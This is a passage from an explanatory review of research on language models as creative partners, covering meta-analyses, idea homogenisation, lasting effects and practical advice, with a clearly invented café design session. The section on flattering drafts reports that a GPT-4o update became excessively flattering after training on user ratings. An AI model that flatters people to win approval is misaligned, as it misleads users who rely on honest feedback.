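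These correlations were measured after the models had read the instructions but before they had written anything. They weakened once the models had answered, except within Google's Gemma 3 family. Likeness was unrelated to size in the control task and in a brain network that deals with sensation and movement, so larger models don't simply resemble brains more in general. However, in most comparisons the models resembled the brains about as much when people were naming properties as when they were inventing uses. Much of what the brains and models share may therefore be ordinary knowledge of objects, such as that a brick is more like a stone than like a candle.

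Ismayilzada and colleagues also compared versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A version trained for creativity matched the brain activity behind people's more creative answers but not their less creative ones. A version trained on written reasoning had a slightly negative match with the activity behind the creative answers. This raises the possibility that training models to find single correct answers makes their representations less like those of people having original ideas. But the estimates are rough, and in one of the main comparisons the range of plausible values for the creativity-trained model's match with the creative answers included zero. A similar reasoning-trained version of Qwen also did not show the negative match.

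Even a strong match would show only that a model and a brain arrange objects in a similar way. They could still search through those objects differently. To find out whether people and models search alike, researchers would have to change something during the search and see whether the ideas change, as Leckie and colleagues did when they pushed a model to switch from one group of animals to another. Brain scans record activity without changing it. They also can't show whether a model's version of that activity comes with any feeling, which matters most to Jefferson and Holyoak.

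## Is a language model a good creative partner?

How much a language model helps with creative work depends on what the person would otherwise have done. Someone naming a new shop could instead think alone, ask a friend or leave the whole job to the model. A person with a model may do better than a person alone but worse than two people working together, so studies that make different comparisons can seem to disagree when they don't.

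### Compared with one person, or with the model alone

On average, people do better creative work with a model than without one. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement* combined 44 studies and found that people with AI scored 0.54 standard deviations higher than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical person with AI would score higher than about 70 per cent of people without it. The true average gain could plausibly be from 0.27 to 0.81 standard deviations, and studies with positive results seem more likely to have been published. Non-experts gained more than experts.

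Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found almost the same advantage, 0.53, across 1,955 results from 420 papers on all kinds of work. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and will repeat the analysis as new studies appear. The paper also compared people using AI with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Only 171 results allowed this comparison, and in those, people using AI did worse by 0.35 standard deviations.

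That comparison is slightly unfair to the combination. If people and AI are equally good at a task, one of them will still score higher in any given experiment by luck, so the higher score overstates the true ability of both on average. With 50 people or answers in each group, however, the overstatement is only about 0.08 standard deviations, which explains a small part of the gap. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that the combination did better when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. The studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways too, so this doesn't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

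These averages cover many tasks, and on tasks that involve making something, people and AI performed about equally well on their own. *Generative AI has not yet surpassed humans in creative idea generation* combined 17 studies published up to January 2025 and also found only a small difference in favour of the models, which could have been due to chance.

*AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (2026) had two AI agents develop ideas together without a person. Either one agent produced ideas and the other judged them, or both agents did both. Each arrangement beat a single AI and pairs of people on creativity and novelty. The experiment didn't test people working with a model, so it can't show whether a person would have added anything.

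### Compared with another person

A fairer test of a model as a partner compares it with a human partner. Lai, Luchini and colleagues (2026), in *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, randomly assigned people to work with each other (68 pairs) or with GPT-4o (72 people). Both groups listed uses for everyday objects and wrote short stories. Partners took turns and alternated who went first.

Roger Beaty and Clin Lai, two of the researchers, told McAuliffe (2026), in *Q&A*, that two people working together listed about 10 uses for each object, while a person working with GPT-4o listed about 12. The model's ideas were also longer, at about 13 words compared with three. The human-AI pairs' ideas seemed more original at first, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers accounted for length.

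Adjusting for length is debatable, because the Alternative Uses Test traditionally gives credit for detail. "A doorstop for a nursery, painted like a sleeping cat" is arguably a better answer than "doorstop". But the adjustment makes sense for judging who has better ideas, since a user can ask a model to add detail to someone else's idea.

When the researchers pooled everyone's ideas, those from the human-AI pairs were also more alike than those from the human pairs. Part of this difference comes from the study's design, because the 68 human pairs drew on 136 people's memories, while the 72 people working with GPT-4o drew on 72 people's memories and one model. But even when the researchers compared only people's own ideas, these were more alike among people who had worked with GPT-4o. Ideas became more varied in both groups as the work went on, but the increase was larger and steadier in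 the human pairs.

Lai suggests that people may have been less engaged when they worked with the model. Priming could also explain the result, because GPT-4o may have suggested similar uses for a fork to many people, while each human partner suggested different ones. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations, which would call for different remedies. It also had no group of people working alone, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o made people's ideas less varied or human partners made them more varied.

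Hemmatian, Keshmirian and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Player Alternate Uses Test*, included a condition without a partner. In three four-minute sessions, 62 students came up with uses for a book, a fork and a tin can. They chatted with another student in one session, chatted with GPT-4 in another, and read 16 ideas that someone else had already written in the third. The researchers told GPT-4 to give one idea per turn in a single sentence, which removed the advantage it could have gained from writing longer answers.

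About 225 online raters scored the ideas from 1 to 5 for originality. Ideas from sessions with GPT-4 scored 0.11 points lower than those from sessions with a student, which could easily be due to chance. Hemmatian and colleagues call the two partners equivalent because any real difference is probably smaller than 0.33 points. That is a loose standard, since the highly creative human ideas and the GPT-4 ideas that the students read differed by only 0.23 points. Still, when the model's answers were kept short, neither study found it to be a better partner than a human.

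The results also depended on the person. Students who scored high on a questionnaire about drive, meaning how hard they pursue what they want, had ideas that were 0.25 points more original with GPT-4 than after only reading a list. Students with low drive scored 0.35 points lower with a human partner than with the list. In human pairs, the ideas of students who said they had left the thinking to their partner were less original, but that comparison included only 20 students. All these results are exploratory.

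Both studies used short, simple tasks and models that are now old. The type of task may matter a great deal. Huang and colleagues describe evidence that unrestricted help from a model made people more creative on simple tasks but less creative on complex ones, where its suggestions held them back.

### Better stories that resemble each other

In a well-known 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write very short stories. Some wrote alone, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. According to Lee (2026), in *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까*, a Korean article on the sameness of AI writing, 600 readers rated the stories from the five-idea group 8.1 per cent higher for novelty and 9.0 per cent higher for usefulness than those written alone. Writers who were less creative to begin with gained more, about 10.7 per cent in novelty.

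The stories also became more alike. Having one idea from GPT-4 raised a story's similarity to the others by 10.7 per cent of the range found among stories that people wrote alone, and having up to five ideas raised it by 8.9 per cent. The writers saw the model's ideas but didn't talk to it or develop anything with it, so the experiment didn't test collaboration.

Later studies mostly agree. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 19 studies and found that people who used AI produced work that was more alike. A shorter version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the effect at 0.33 standard deviations, which is small. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the effect was strongest when people had a defined problem to solve, such as improving public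 transport, and weaker on open-ended tasks, such as finding uses for a paperclip. Most professional design briefs are closer to the public transport problem, so common laboratory tasks, such as finding uses for a brick or a fork, may understate the effect on real work.

The individual gain can coexist with the collective loss because a writer's reward usually depends on one story and no reader sees all 293.

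### What remains when the model is gone

The few studies of creative work suggest that people keep little of the improvement they get from a language model once they stop using it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed 61 students through a week of creative tasks. Students with ChatGPT did better for five days. On the seventh day, when they worked without it, they were back where they started, and they were still there after 30 days. But their work remained more alike than before.

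Surprisingly, the similarity lasted longer than the improvement. Ordinary priming is unlikely to last a month, so the students may have learned a similar way of answering from ChatGPT, though the study was small. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that similarity carries over to later tasks, but Dolan notes that only a few studies had tested this.

People working alone can also catch up with those using a chatbot. Rice Business' *What's the Secret to Continuous Creativity With Gen AI?* describes experiments by Yingyue Luna Luan, Yeun Joon Kim and Jing Zhou in which people solved social and environmental problems over ten rounds. Those with a chatbot started well ahead on ratings of novelty and usefulness but stopped improving. Those working alone got better with practice and caught up by the seventh round. Most chatbot users just kept asking for more ideas.

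In a further experiment, the researchers taught some users to develop ideas with the chatbot instead. A user might propose an idea, ask the chatbot whether it was practical, revise it, add a limit such as a budget and revise it again. The trained users' joint work with the chatbot improved from task to task, while untrained users' work did not. This is the best evidence that how people use a model affects how much they gain, but it doesn't show what the trained users could do on their own afterwards.

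Using a model may also reduce people's motivation when they next work without one. *与ChatGPT合作更高效，但为何也可能让人更没动力？* (2026), an article in the Chinese outlet 虎嗅网, reports on four experiments in which 3,562 people did workplace tasks such as writing a Facebook post, drafting a welcome email and suggesting improvements to a product. ChatGPT improved the work people did with it, but the improvement didn't reliably carry over to the next task, which they did alone. People also found that task more boring and were less motivated by it, though they felt more in control.

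Outside creative work, the evidence on lasting effects is mixed. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had just used AI to help with reading problems solved 76 per cent of the next ones alone, while people who had received no help solved 89 per cent. But *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no harm once the assistant was gone, and a modest benefit for people with less education. Both studies tested people immediately afterwards, so they provide little evidence about the effects of using a model every day for a year.

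The way AI helps seems to affect how much skill people keep. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which school students practised mathematics with unrestricted AI and later did worse without it. A version that worked more like a tutor largely avoided this harm. A novelist who asks AI for questions about a plot may similarly keep more skill than one who asks it for the plot, but this is a guess based on a study of mathematics.

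### Whose ideas should come first?

People have good reason to think before they consult a model, because seeing examples tends to narrow their own ideas. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Innovating with Generative AI* that models add to this problem by giving typical ideas, which then make it harder for the user to think of others.

The user's own ideas may also be the ones the model is least likely to supply. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) compared the uses that 241 people thought of for a brick and a knife with lists of the same length from GPT-5-mini, a small model. The good human ideas tended to fall in areas of meaning that the model's ideas didn't cover. A person who reads the model's list first risks missing those ideas.

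But people get stuck on their own first ideas too, and an unusual outside example can help. In Hemmatian and colleagues' study, students who read highly creative human ideas in their first session scored 0.32 points higher in later sessions than those who had read GPT-4's ideas. The later sessions used different objects, so the students couldn't have reused the ideas, but they may have learned what a highly original answer looks like. The groups were small and uneven, and the researchers are repeating the experiment.

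So both the examples people see and when they see them seem to matter. The same is true of the model. If a user begins by pasting in their five ideas, those become part of its context and are likely to make its suggestions more similar to them. The simplest way to avoid both problems is for the person and the model to start separately and compare lists afterwards. De Freitas and colleagues similarly recommend that team members work privately before putting their ideas into an anonymous pool.

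No experiment described here directly compares the final ideas of people who start alone with those of people who start with the model. Starting alone also takes time, and someone who has spent an hour on a problem may be too tired to make good use of the model's list.

### Do models flatter drafts?

A partner who praises everything is little help in choosing between ideas. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, asks them to act as a firm sounding board instead of handing out praise. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks for honest opinions expressed with tact. It also warns against changing too much. For example, a writer who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content rewritten.

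Guidance doesn't guarantee how a model will behave. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like praise, so training that rewards what people like can encourage flattery. De Freitas and colleagues think models probably still tend to side with the user. It is less clear how strongly this affects current models' comments on creative drafts.

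The wording of the request probably matters too. Someone who asks "I love this ending, what do you think?" has told the model which answer they want. A user can instead leave out their opinion and who wrote the draft, and ask for the three places where a reader is most likely to lose interest. This should reduce flattery, but a model will usually name three such places even if the draft has fewer.

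### Working advice

The table gives advice based on these findings and earlier ones about how people and models come up with ideas. "Tested" means an experiment has tried the advice itself, and "inferred" means the advice follows from a mechanism researchers have studied in another setting.

| Advice | Mechanism | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Write down your own ideas first, and don't show them to the model yet. | Examples narrow people's ideas, and earlier text shapes a model's. | Inferred |
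| Ask for many short ideas, then for a revision that makes them differ. | A long early answer fills the context and draws later ideas towards it. | Tested for variety in models, but not for quality |
| Open a fresh session when ideas start to repeat or the direction changes, and give it a new cue. | A new session clears the context but keeps the same weights, and so the same favourite answers. | New cues tested, timing inferred |
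| Ask how distant things work when you need a mechanism. | Models tend to borrow functions, while people more often borrow appearances. | Partly tested |
| Improve a few ideas instead of asking for more. | People who only ask for ideas stop improving. | Tested |
| Choose the ideas yourself, from a list in one plain style. | Smooth writing can make a weak idea look strong, and models are poor at predicting which plans will work. | Inferred |

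The advice on distant analogies needs the most care, because most of the models that Liu, Dubova and colleagues tested were no more original when given a random source. Asking for a function suits what models already do well, and it makes most sense when the user knows what a thing has to do but not how. A designer who wants a colour, a texture or a mood may do better to look at real objects, since people readily borrow such qualities and models often overlook them.

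Models can sometimes help choose among ideas, too. They did badly at predicting which research proposals experts would prefer, but they did well when they could run experiments and see the results. If a cheap trial can show which idea is best, the choice should be based on its results. Otherwise, De Freitas and colleagues recommend putting all the ideas into a common format and hiding who or what produced them. They also recommend withholding the AI's reasons for its own ratings, because judges who see a persuasive explanation are less likely to check the idea for themselves.

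### A short design session

Suppose the owner of a small café asks a language model how to stop wet umbrellas dripping on the floor. The session is invented, and the answers are only what a model might plausibly say.

She spends ten minutes alone and writes down eight ideas. Most are ordinary, such as a bucket by the door and paper sleeves. One is a rail above the window boxes, so that the drips water her herbs. She thought of it because she waters those herbs every morning.

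She then asks a model for thirty ideas of up to eight words each, without mentioning her own. The list contains several stands, a few absorbent mats and five "smart" products with sensors. She asks the model to revise it so that no two ideas deal with the water in the same way. The new list includes ideas for catching the water, soaking it up, blowing it off and spinning it off.

Next, she asks the model how animals, plants and machines get water off a surface. She describes the function because a request for an umbrella stand inspired by a dog might well produce one that just looks like a dog. The model mentions a dog shaking itself, a salad spinner and a windscreen wiper. The wiper leads to the idea of a slot with rubber edges that wipe an umbrella as the customer pushes it through.

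After a few more requests, nearly every idea has rubber edges. She opens a new session and asks how a theatre cloakroom attendant would deal with fifty wet umbrellas. The model's answer is numbered hooks over a gutter. The numbers make her remember that her customers keep their umbrellas at their tables because somebody took one from the door last winter. The model had no information about the theft, which rules out the bucket.

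She copies the best ideas from every source into one list, with one plain line for each, and shuffles them. The next day she and a barista choose from the list separately. Both pick the window rail, and the barista also picks the wiping slot.

Now she goes back to the model to develop the rail. She asks what could go wrong with it, without saying that it was her idea. One answer is that the window boxes might flood. She weighs an umbrella dry and then wet, and finds that it carries 60 grams of water, so twenty umbrellas could drip up to 1.2 litres on a rainy morning. That is too much for two small boxes of herbs. She adds a drain, moves the rail to where customers can see it from their tables, and hangs six umbrellas there on the next wet day.

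The model suggested a wide range of ideas and raised a useful objection. The owner brought up the window boxes and the theft, and weighing settled the question of flooding. Someone who had asked for "creative umbrella storage ideas" and taken the first answer might have ended up with a sensor instead.

### When to rely on a model

Relying on a model makes most sense when one person needs a usable idea and can check whether it works. The café owner doesn't care whether a café in another town has the same rail. Models also help when a problem crosses fields the person knows little about, which is consistent with the larger gains for non-experts. De Freitas and colleagues add that people will tell a model ideas they would be embarrassed to raise in a meeting.

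A long list is less useful than its length suggests, though. In most creative work, only the best idea matters. Suppose a person's ideas and a model's are equally good on average, and that quality follows a bell curve. The best of five ideas from the person would be about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of fifty equally varied ideas would be about 2.2 above it. But if the model's ideas vary only half as much in quality, the best of its fifty would be about 1.1 above the average, no better than the best of the person's five. The halving is an assumption, but the example shows why variety matters even to a user who wants only one idea. The user must also be able to recognise the best idea, which gets harder as the list grows.

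Relying on a model is riskier when variety across many people matters. If 200 designers enter a competition and all begin with the same model, the judges may see the same few concepts repeatedly, even if the model helped each designer improve their own entry. Switching to another company's model probably won't help much, since different companies' models tend to produce similar ideas. Teachers, publishers and research funders have reason to worry about this even if the people submitting work to them do not. An entrant who wants to stand out can use the model's first answers as a list of what others are likely to submit.

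Polishing with a model can also make writing less distinctive. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) reports that models that polished people's texts kept the main content but made the styles more alike. Variation in the complexity of the writing fell by 21 to 50 per cent, depending on the texts and the model. A model can therefore follow Anthropic's advice not to rewrite an essay's content and still remove much of what made it sound like its author.

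People can also pick up a model's wording and use it when they speak without the model. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common in unscripted podcast conversation after its release. In an experiment with 496 people, participants started using the chatbot's words themselves after a single short chat, even with an unrelated task in between, though picking up a few words is far from losing one's own voice.

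People who work with a model may also feel that the result is less their own. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes a study in which people took 48 per cent of the responsibility for ideas they had developed with ChatGPT, compared with 64 per cent in a control group. This may matter much more to a poet than to someone writing a product description.

A writer who wants to protect their style can ask the model for comments instead of a new draft, and make the changes themselves. The model then affects which sentences change but supplies fewer of the words. This advice is an inference from the effects of polishing, and the writer could still pick up vocabulary from the comments.
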